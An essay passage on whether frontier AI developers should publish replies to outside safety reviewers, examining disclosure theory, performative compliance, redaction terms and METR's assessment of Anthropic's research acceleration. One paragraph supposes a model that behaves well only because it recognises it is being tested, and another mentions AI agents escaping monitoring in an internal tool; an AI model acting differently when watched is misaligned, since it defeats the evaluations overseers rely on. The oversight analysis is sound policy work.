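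Grossman suggests a partial way round this. When a product's quality is too hard to describe or prove, the seller can guarantee something that is easy to observe. A carmaker can't easily prove that it built a car well, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Similarly, a developer that can't prove its model is safe could promise to close a specific gap in its monitoring by a set date. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker has to pay when the car fails, whereas a developer that misses its date may suffer only embarrassment.

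Readers also have to notice the silence and know that the developer had something to answer. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can always tell when the salesman is holding something back, which he acknowledges is an extreme assumption. A developer that expects bad results may avoid the review. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication of the findings as long as the review's purpose and dates became public. A sceptical reader might infer that the missing findings were bad, but they warn that a bare announcement of a review could falsely reassure readers who take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate.

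This is a good reason for the reviewer to publish the list of unaddressed recommendations, as they propose. Each missing answer would then be visible whether or not the developer cooperated. Kalkar and colleagues apply similar scepticism in the review itself, where they want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid verdict so that a company can't improve its result by withholding information.

Readers have limited time, even when every finding is public. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of many facts, and the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better, but never learns what they are. A developer who has 20 findings to answer, but whose readers will read only five replies, would have a similar reason to answer the five easiest.

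The remaining assumption is that replying does a developer little harm. That may be true for a developer that can announce a finished repair, but it is less so for one that has to admit to a serious weakness it hasn't fixed. Charnock and colleagues note that courts may compel disclosure of incident reports and board minutes once a company has shared them with a reviewer. If a developer accepted a criticism in a public reply, a plaintiff could use the reply without needing a court order. The developers with the most to admit would probably face the most harm, so they would be more likely to stay silent than in the example, where the harm is the same for every developer.

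Grossman's seller also has an immediate reason to care what buyers believe, because their beliefs set his price. But few customers are likely to choose an AI model by reading its developer's reply to METR. Silence would therefore hurt a developer only if someone else who matters to it, such as an insurer, an investor or a regulator, read the replies and acted on them.

### The right of reply

Another argument for publishing replies is fairness. A critical review can damage a company's reputation, so the company should be able to answer where the same readers will see it. This argument holds whether or not replies improve anyone's conduct.

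A developer's claim to a published reply gets stronger as reviewers gain independence. Charnock and colleagues want reviewers to have full control over their reports, and they would not let developers redact findings just because they are unfavourable. A developer that gives up its veto over a report has a reasonable claim to space for a reply. It may also be more willing to give up the veto if it knows it can answer in public.

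Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a right could work for independent verification organisations, licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements. After receiving the final findings, a company could correct the problem, dispute the finding with reasons, or both. It would document what it had done, and the reviewer would retest the system, including for new faults the correction might have caused. Technical disputes would go to a panel that had taken no part in the original evaluation. The idea comes from British financial regulation, where the regulator can require an independent expert review of a firm. Anything unresolved would remain visible in the assessment record.

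However, only the company and the body overseeing the reviewers would receive that full record. The public would get a structured statement of what the reviewer assessed, the overall result and its limitations. So a developer can have a full and fair hearing without publishing its reply, and fairness calls for a public reply mainly when the criticism is also public.

Fairness justifies letting developers reply, but it also leaves them free to say nothing. The arguments about commitments and silence, however, depend on developers replying even when they would rather not.

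Anyone who defends the developer's right of reply as fair should also want the reviewer to be free to publish a response. Under contracts like OpenAI's, a developer could publish a rebuttal and then refuse the reviewer permission to answer it.

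## The case that published replies become a performance

Sceptics doubt that a developer would answer its reviewers honestly and in detail, though they accept that it could. The developer chooses the wording and benefits from a good impression whether or not it is accurate. If the sceptics are right, publishing replies would mostly teach developers to write more persuasive ones. Economists have explained why readers would learn little from such replies, and sociologists have explained why companies would keep writing them.

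### Cheap talk

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that a seller may stay silent but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models of what economists call cheap talk, in which nobody can verify what the sender says and the sender can lie without penalty. Most real communication falls somewhere between these two cases.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much cheap talk can convey. A sender has information that a receiver lacks, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its approach alone, the sender in effect reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

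Suppose the risk from a model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The developer knows the figure, and readers set their level of concern equal to the risk they expect. The developer wants them to be 10 points less concerned than they should be. If readers believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a risk of 60 would announce 50, so readers can't trust exact figures.

But readers can believe a vaguer statement. Suppose the developer can say only that the risk is below 70 or that it is at least 70. Readers assume the middle of the range, which is 35 or 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 wants readers to think it is 60, which is 25 points from either, so it has no preference between the statements. Developers with less risk prefer the first statement and developers with more risk prefer the second, so both are believable. When developers want readers to underestimate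 the risk by 10 points, no finer set of statements would be believable.

The dividing line x depends on the gap d between the concern the truth warrants and the lower concern the developer wants. When the warranted concern is exactly x, the developer wants x − d, which has to be halfway between x/2 and (x + 100)/2, so x = 50 + 2d. With a gap of 20, the line is at 90, and the developer makes the reassuring statement in nearly every case. With a gap of 25, the line reaches 100, so the developer always makes the reassuring statement and readers learn nothing from it.

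According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, the result is equivalent to "babbling", where the receiver ignores the message. Developers and the public are somewhere in between. Neither wants a catastrophe, but the developer pays for the fix and suffers the embarrassment, so readers should expect to learn something from its replies, though less than they need.

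A company that publishes a plain falsehood in its reply risks a lawsuit or a contradiction from its reviewer. Vague wording avoids most of that risk because it is true after almost any change the company makes.

Cheap-talk models only partly support the sceptics, though, because the readers in them know what the developer wants and discount what it says. The models explain why an empty reply would be uninformative, but not why a company would bother to write one.

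### Form without practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their policies, offices and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. These bring support and resources whether or not they help with the work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and strict inspection would make the mismatch public. Organisations therefore let their daily work diverge from their formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. These organisations avoid measuring results, and inspection becomes a ceremony. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information about cure rates.

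A developer's procedure for answering reviewers could decouple from its engineering work in the same way. The procedure might include a responsible executive, a numbered list of responses and a quarterly update, while the engineers who would have to extend the monitoring never see the list.

Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. Customers can usually tell when a factory makes bad goods, but a school depends more on public confidence. AI safety is closer to the school, because a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the safeguards were good or the developer was lucky. Outsiders also help to maintain the ceremony. Meyer and Rowan describe accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies that accept credentials and vague goals at face value because inspecting would be more disruptive. This may be why a company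 would write replies that careful readers discount, since a customer or an official may need only a document to point to.

Their article is theoretical, and they leave its propositions for others to test. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society badly overall.

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) studied what can happen when courts have to judge such procedures. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Her 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, argued that this left employers to work out what the law required and how to measure their own compliance. Virtually all companies now have antidiscrimination policies, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. Edelman attributes this partly to the managers who decide what the law means in daily practice,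 but underrepresentation has other causes too, so it doesn't by itself show that the policies achieved nothing. According to *Working Law*, courts increasingly deferred to companies' internal procedures and eventually treated having them as compliance, so symbolic compliance was enough. This change in the courts is more worrying for AI, because it suggests that a legal duty to reply could end up rewarding paperwork.

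Illinois's SB 315 could be vulnerable to performative replies. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance with those requirements. An auditor deciding whether a developer uses third parties properly might rely on a tidy file of replies because it is convenient evidence.

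Since the early 1980s, auditing in Britain and North America has spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. He objects that auditors often check an organisation's systems for controlling itself and have little contact with the work, so the organisation learns to produce records that are easy to audit. A developer could show that every recommendation had an owner, a status and a written answer, and an auditor could confirm all of it without anyone testing the model again. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024), a later response to critics, describes the audit trail as something that shapes the organisation that keeps it. Staff who have to record the status of a repair every month may start to care about finishing it, or they may just get better at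 filling in the record.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied a similar worry to AI in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund. Audit washing means using a weak audit to give false assurance about a system, by analogy with greenwashing. They argued that the risk is high when nobody has settled who should audit, what the audit covers or which standard applies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* also warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Published replies could give false assurance even when the review is rigorous. If a developer announces that METR reviewed its work and that the company has responded to every recommendation, it uses METR's credibility to support answers that METR may not have seen.

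People make much the same charge against boilerplate explanations under corporate governance codes and against public consultations on new regulations.

### Six ways to reply without answering

A developer could use any of these tactics without lying. Developers also use some of them innocently, which makes them harder to object to.

The developer can narrow the review before it starts. If a reviewer has five days and sees only the finished product, the developer may truthfully say later that it resolved every issue the review raised. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed published practice and found that outsiders mostly tested models after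 the developer had added its safeguards. OpenAI also narrowed its gpt-oss review by allowing reviewers to recommend only what the company could do within 14 business days, though it had a release to plan. Much of the safety evidence gets no outside review. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. Even perfect replies to external reviewers would not address those internal evaluations.

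A developer can answer a weaker version of the criticism than the one the reviewer made. Suppose a reviewer objects that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and the developer replies that it has run twice as many tests and the model behaved well in all of them. That would answer a complaint about sample size, but the model may have recognised the new tests too. OpenAI's reply about closed models partly had this problem, although the reviewer had asked for one particular calculation, so OpenAI may have just answered the request.

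A developer can also relabel existing work as a response. Suppose it decides in March to hire ten people to monitor its AI agents. In June a reviewer recommends better monitoring, and in July the developer lists the hiring under "actions taken in response to the review". The hiring may help, but it was already planned, and the reviewer may have known about it and wanted something more. Counts like the Belfer Center's are vulnerable to this because they rely on the company to say which finding led to which safeguard.

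A developer can also promise change without setting a date. If it plans to "expand monitoring over time", it can never miss its target. Many commitments in developers' safety frameworks are similarly hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment at the time to "solicit input from external experts in relevant domains". A single conversation with such experts would arguably have met it. The evaluation gave Anthropic 50% for replication by third parties, because the company promised to publish materials but didn't require anyone outside to repeat the tests. Still, as Meyer and Rowan point out, an organisation that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements fall short.

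Having the last word helps a developer most when the reviewer needs the company's permission to publish. The developer can announce that later work has resolved a weakness the reviewer reported, and the contract keeps the reviewer from saying whether that is true. Frequent updates make this tactic easier. Brundage and colleagues note that companies often change their systems without giving third parties access to assess the new risks. A developer can then reply that the finding concerned an earlier version, and nobody outside the company can check whether the current one still has the fault.

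The sixth tactic is to accept only the easy recommendations. For example, a reviewer might ask for clearer wording in twelve places and for one experiment that would take a month. The developer rewrites the twelve passages, skips the experiment and reports that it has adopted 12 of 13 recommendations, or 92%.

### What an adoption rate hides

Suppose a reviewer makes 20 recommendations. Adopting each of the 15 minor ones would remove 1 unit of risk, and adopting each of the 5 major ones would remove 9. Adopting all 20 would remove 15 + 45 = 60 units.

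| What the developer does | Adoption rate | Share of the 60 units removed |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the 15 minor recommendations | 15 / 20 = 75% | 15 / 60 = 25% |
| Adopts the 5 major recommendations | 5 / 20 = 25% | 45 / 60 = 75% |
| Counts all 20 as adopted, but does a third of the work on each major one | 20 / 20 = 100% | 30 / 60 = 50% |

A reader who compared the first two developers by adoption rate would prefer the one that removed only a third as much risk as the other. The third developer looks perfect by this measure but has left half the risk in place, assuming that doing a third of the work on a major recommendation removes 3 of its 9 units of risk. The third case resembles the dispute between OpenAI and METR over the criteria for High capability.

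The rate also depends on how the reviewer divides up the requests. If the reviewer had split each major recommendation into three smaller ones, the list would have 30 items and the first developer's rate would fall to 50%, although it had done the same work. Reviewers, like developers, could be tempted to inflate a published rate. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that developers fund some of the outside evaluators whose work they cite, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract might add a few easy requests so that both sides look good.

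Adding up units of risk is a simplification that makes the first developer look better than it is. If an attacker needs only one way in, closing fifteen small gaps while leaving five large ones open may remove almost none of the risk.

Readers would learn more from separate adoption rates for each level of severity, provided the reviewer sets the levels before seeing the reply. OpenAI acted on most of the urgent recommendations for gpt-oss and few of the others, so by this measure it did not favour trivial requests. An urgent recommendation isn't necessarily hard to carry out, but the record still doesn't fit the sceptics' prediction very well.

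### The answer to the sceptics

Supporters of publication can reply that even a hollow answer gives critics something to quote, which silence does not. Because OpenAI had put its account in writing, METR could show that OpenAI had overstated its progress on the criteria for High capability.

But this works only if someone with enough knowledge and the freedom to publish reads the reply. Otherwise, a confident reply that doesn't address the criticism could be worse than none, because readers may think the developer has dealt with a question they would otherwise know was open. The sceptics' case is strong where reviewers can't publish a rejoinder, and weaker where they can. Critics have also had longer to collect evidence in other fields, especially in scientific journals, where readers can compare authors' replies with the criticisms.

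Supporters can also say that commitments made for show sometimes bind later. Meyer and Rowan themselves acknowledge that staff who take part in public displays of good faith often feel obliged to make things work behind the scenes, partly to avoid embarrassment. They thought such displays might even be the most reasonable way to get staff's best efforts. A safety team could cite its company's published promise when arguing about next quarter's budget.

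Laws can also make a voluntary practice binding. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* now covers those policies alongside California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Illinois law requires such a framework, which lawmakers might have found harder to demand if no company had already written one.

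Voluntary commitments can weaken as well. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on a third-party review which found that leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The courts Edelman studied did give companies' symbolic procedures legal weight, but they did so by accepting the procedures as enough. A law that copied today's replies could lock in today's low standard. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman's book, leaves the conditions under which symbolic structures might work to further research. On audits in general, Raji, Xu and colleagues conclude in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that audits alone are unlikely to make algorithms accountable and that much depends on how institutions design them.

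One way to tell a performance from a substantive reply is to ask whether a developer that had done nothing could have published the same words without lying. Such a developer could have written that it takes the finding seriously and continues to invest in monitoring, but not that monitoring coverage of its programming agent rose from 10% to 90% by 1 September and that the reviewer may query the logs.

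Readers learn the most when, after the reply, the reviewer repeats the test that produced the finding and gets a different result. Kalkar and colleagues propose retests that are proportionate to the problem and cover the settings where people use the system. For the five major recommendations in the example, readers would learn far more from five retests than from the 75% figure.

When a developer rejects a recommendation and explains why, the system stays the same, so the reply needs a different test. It is substantive if it gives readers something new to check, such as data or a prediction that could turn out wrong. OpenAI's claim that allowing several attempts per task would add little to gpt-oss's biology scores meets this standard because outsiders can test it.

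## The case for withholding replies, and what redaction leaves the reader

A reply to a safety review has to address the same details as the criticism, and a developer may have good reasons to keep those details private. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its alternative is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

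### Reasons for saying little

Suppose a reviewer finds that a developer's monitoring misses AI agents working in one internal tool, and the developer replies that a fix will be ready in March. Until then, an intruder could learn from the published reply where nobody is watching. That is a good reason to withhold the reply, but it usually no longer applies once the fix works. Anthropic repaired the monitoring bug that METR found in its March embedded assessment within a day, so it could have replied in full almost immediately. Weaknesses that nobody knows how to fix are a harder case, because a developer could stay silent about them indefinitely. Even then, it could say that it accepts the finding and when it will report again, without describing the weakness.

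Trade secrets are harder to work around. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with the companies' past dealings, who said that what a developer considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer answering a claim that its models are improving dangerously fast might have to reveal how much computing power went into them. Anthropic has also argued that such details could speed up other developers. If AI is already advancing too fast, a company may benefit everyone by keeping useful methods from its rivals. But a company protecting its commercial interests would make the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which motive led to any one of them.

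Secrecy also has a downside for safety. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how competitors handle practical problems such as monitoring, because sharing detailed information privately between competitors is socially and legally difficult. A developer that withholds the details of a fix from the public therefore also withholds them from other companies that may need the same fix.

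The companies also fear that evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters. Measures under discussion include having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March attackers stole a key and ran up charges on public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. Fear of leaks is mainly a reason to show reviewers less, and a weaker reason for a developer to reply in private, since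 private replies give the reviewer more secrets to guard.

A published reply also creates legal exposure, because a written acceptance shows that the company knew about a problem by a certain date. Replies also take time to write. If each of the 22 recommendations on gpt-oss took an engineer half a day and a lawyer an hour, a full reply would need 11 days of engineering time and about three days of legal time. OpenAI could manage that, but the work would come in the last weeks before a release and fall to people who might otherwise be making the repairs. METR has also acknowledged that disclosure could give developers an incentive not to discover risks in the first place, according to *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a summary of one of its notes.

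The worries about rivals and attackers justify keeping particular facts out of a reply, but they are poor reasons to withhold whether the company accepts a recommendation, because disclosing a refusal seldom helps either group.

### Who controls publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved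 on. Companies often open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, so this account is better evidence of what they wanted than of what they obtained.

Both companies qualified the story. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, their findings and what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. Anthropic therefore has the most control over new firms, which have the least standing to object. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It told Reuters that it usually cuts confidential details and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract that, by Stan's account, lets reviewers publish confidential details without the developers' consent. Those terms would be much looser than any that METR or Apollo Research has described.

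On 15 October Anthropic announced METR's new access and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Three weeks later METR set out the terms of the first large assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR had started this work in August, before Amodei made his promise.

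OpenAI's terms became public in November, when it signed agreements with its four assessors. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". This rule will be hard to enforce because most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential, so OpenAI will nearly always be able to give another reason for a redaction. Apollo gets more protection from its right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

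Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI could use this clause to suppress an engineer's candid remark. But if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An attestation is therefore a small published reply, because OpenAI has to either confirm a statement or let Apollo tell readers that it declined.

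Amodei's promise, taken literally, allows heavy redaction. He spoke of key findings, and a company can leave those unredacted while removing the evidence for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

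METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) led with the simpler statement that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

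Readers can still examine one measurement in some detail. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A reader can follow this argument and disagree with it, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the tests on the unreleased models, which matter to the result. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards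 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI).

The hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed METR's answer on speed much. The visible measurement is 1.9, and METR's overall judgement is about 2, with a slightly wider range.

The redactions weaken the other conclusions more. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The acceleration would be much less worrying if it came mainly from buying more computers or were about to hit a limit, but readers have to take METR's word on both questions.

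Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the full text, so she was in much the same position as any other careful reader. In September she had argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Readers of the redacted assessment do have to trust that judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. An honest summary of clear-cut evidence loses little, but a second expert might well interpret ambiguous evidence differently, and Anthropic's redactions prevent other experts from examining it.

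The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much a review reveals, because a reviewer who sees few secrets gives the developer little to cut. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the internal risk report and did not have the access that Anthropic announced that month.

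### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a companion piece about the August risk report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

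METR had read a private version of the risk report, and on one important point it was worded differently from the public one. The public version, as Benzinga (2026) reported in August, described Anthropic's research as significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Brinsa compares the two texts:

| | How Anthropic described the speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
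| Public version | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private version | A central estimate just below 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures in the private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

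The public wording is literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. Anthropic also had a reason to lean towards the lower figure, and it told the public that it had become less confident. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Someone who read the public sentence would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic believed the figure was below 2, when Anthropic had written privately that it might be above 2. Trade secrecy is a weak explanation for the difference, because a rival couldn't learn how to do anything from the missing words, and they were public by November.

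The figure matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold at a factor of two. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. This is probably the early warning threshold that METR had in mind.

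"Twice as fast" also depends on the comparison. Suppose progress used to run at a pace of 1 and now runs at 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes research 2 / 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. The policy compares today's pace with the past, which means Anthropic has reached two. The public risk report, according to Benzinga, compared it with research done without AI, which leaves Anthropic well short. If AI's share stayed at 80%, Anthropic would not reach two on that comparison until progress ran at about 2.7 times the old pace. Either comparison is defensible, but a reader needs to know which one the company is using and whether it chose before or after seeing the result.

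Cotra concluded from the public text of METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Investors can sue if such a filing omits important facts, so legal risk is sometimes a reason to disclose information.

### Anthropic's letter to Parliament

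Anthropic's most direct published reply to METR's assessment came because a politician asked for one. On 27 November Pip White, who leads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, received a letter from Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), Byrne wanted either the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction. White (2026) answered on the day of the deadline.

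| Question | White's answer | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Is Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as before? | Anthropic broadly agrees with METR | Which parts, if any, it doubts |
| Is AI the main cause? | Broad agreement, noting METR's substantial uncertainty | What the redacted evidence shows |
| Why did Anthropic redact the evidence? | It is highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers | Whether this reason fits every redaction |
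| Can the committee see the full report? | No | Why not in confidence |
| Can others check METR's work? | Anthropic accepts that the redactions make this hard, and continues to assess the trade-off | What would change its mind |
| Had the July models crossed the early warning threshold? | Not addressed | Whether Anthropic accepts METR's view |

White may not have been avoiding the last question, since Byrne had written about the main assessment, not the companion review. But Anthropic's position would be most useful on this finding, because it concerns a line Anthropic drew for itself.

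The letter is more candid than most corporate correspondence. White calls METR's findings "serious" and concedes the main objection to Anthropic's own redactions. Readers also learn from the agreement that Anthropic, which has all the data, doesn't think METR badly misread it, and they couldn't have learned that from METR alone. This is some reassurance, although METR and Anthropic looked at largely the same records and could both be wrong.

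Anthropic also risked fairly little by agreeing. Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier", so the company was already on record as worried about the speed of progress. And a finding that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before may alarm regulators but please investors. Anthropic would have had more to lose by accepting a finding that its safeguards were weak.

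White also mentions Amodei's five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and writes that Anthropic has begun taking voluntary steps towards them. The letter refers to Amodei's essay for the details, so it contains no step or date that the committee could hold Anthropic to.

Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day. He recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but pointed out that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for the report on those terms by 11 December. He also told White that her reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition with their peers ahead of public safety.

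Byrne is right about the gap in White's argument. White's stated fear is that the material would help other developers, but they can't use a document they never see. Anthropic might doubt that a committee could keep such material as safely as METR does, but White did not say so. Because she gave her reason in writing, Byrne could show within hours, without seeing any of the evidence, that it didn't fully support the refusal. Supporters of published replies hope for this sort of scrutiny. So far it has tested Anthropic's reasons for secrecy, but someone who reads all three letters still can't judge whether METR was right about the speed of progress or its cause.

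### Partial remedies

Reviewers can tell readers how much is missing, as METR now does near the top of its reports. Its statement for the *Frontier Risk Report* was reassuring, but its November statement was almost the opposite. Readers can reasonably put more weight on their own reading of the *Frontier Risk Report*, and should treat the November report largely as expert testimony.

These statements don't cover evidence that a developer never put in the document, so a report with no redactions can still omit most of the evidence for its conclusions. In its updated review in May, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, yet the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

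If reviewers say only that the missing evidence was important, readers also can't tell which conclusion it supported. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration was stronger than the visible one, which is plausible, but he had to infer it. Reviewers could make this explicit by publishing two estimates, one from the public evidence alone and one from everything they saw. METR's assessment comes close to this on speed, with 1.9 from the benchmark scores and about 2 overall. A similar pair of estimates for the share due to AI would show how far the 80% depends on material readers can't see.

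Delayed release would suit some of the material. Secrets about training lose value as rivals catch up, so a developer could agree to publish redacted passages after a fixed period. White's letter gives no date for this. But delay does more harm as progress speeds up. Benzinga reported Anthropic's "not yet" on 14 August, and METR published the private wording on 5 November, 12 weeks later. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in those weeks as it would once have made in 24. Brinsa argues that the time between an internal advance and its disclosure becomes the period in which oversight happens or doesn't. Historians of the technology and researchers who want to check METR's methods may be content to read the evidence in 2028, but a warning that a company may have crossed its own threshold is most useful immediately.

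Confidential access for officials deals with this better, because officials could see the evidence while it still mattered. METR's note on disclosure suggested several recipients for such access, including government bodies, external researchers and trusted intermediaries. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but thought Congress should want the full text and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

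Officials would need expert help with evidence that divided even the specialists, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. The public would still have to trust someone else's account of the result. But a parliamentary committee doesn't rely on Anthropic's goodwill for its next project, as an evaluator might, and Anthropic doesn't choose its members. The committee could also start with an easier question than how fast AI is improving. It could ask whether each redacted passage would help another developer, and publish the answers without revealing the passages.

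## Do published replies answer the criticism?

Scientific journals have long printed critics' letters and authors' replies, so the record of public replies is much longer in science than in AI. Several groups of researchers have studied how often authors reply, whether they address the criticism and whether they change anything. Most of the findings support the sceptics, although authors respond much better while a journal can still reject their paper.

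### How often authors reply, and how well

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) lets readers post comments online under its papers. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2010) looked at 350 research papers from October 2005 to September 2007 and searched the comments for substantive criticism, meaning a problem that could invalidate the research or make it less reliable. They found such criticism of 105 papers (30%). The papers' authors had replied in 47 of those cases (45%).

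Two editors scored the severity of each criticism from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). The average was 2.2 both for the criticisms that authors answered and for those they ignored. Readers of these exchanges could therefore have learned little about how serious a criticism was from whether the author replied, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference.

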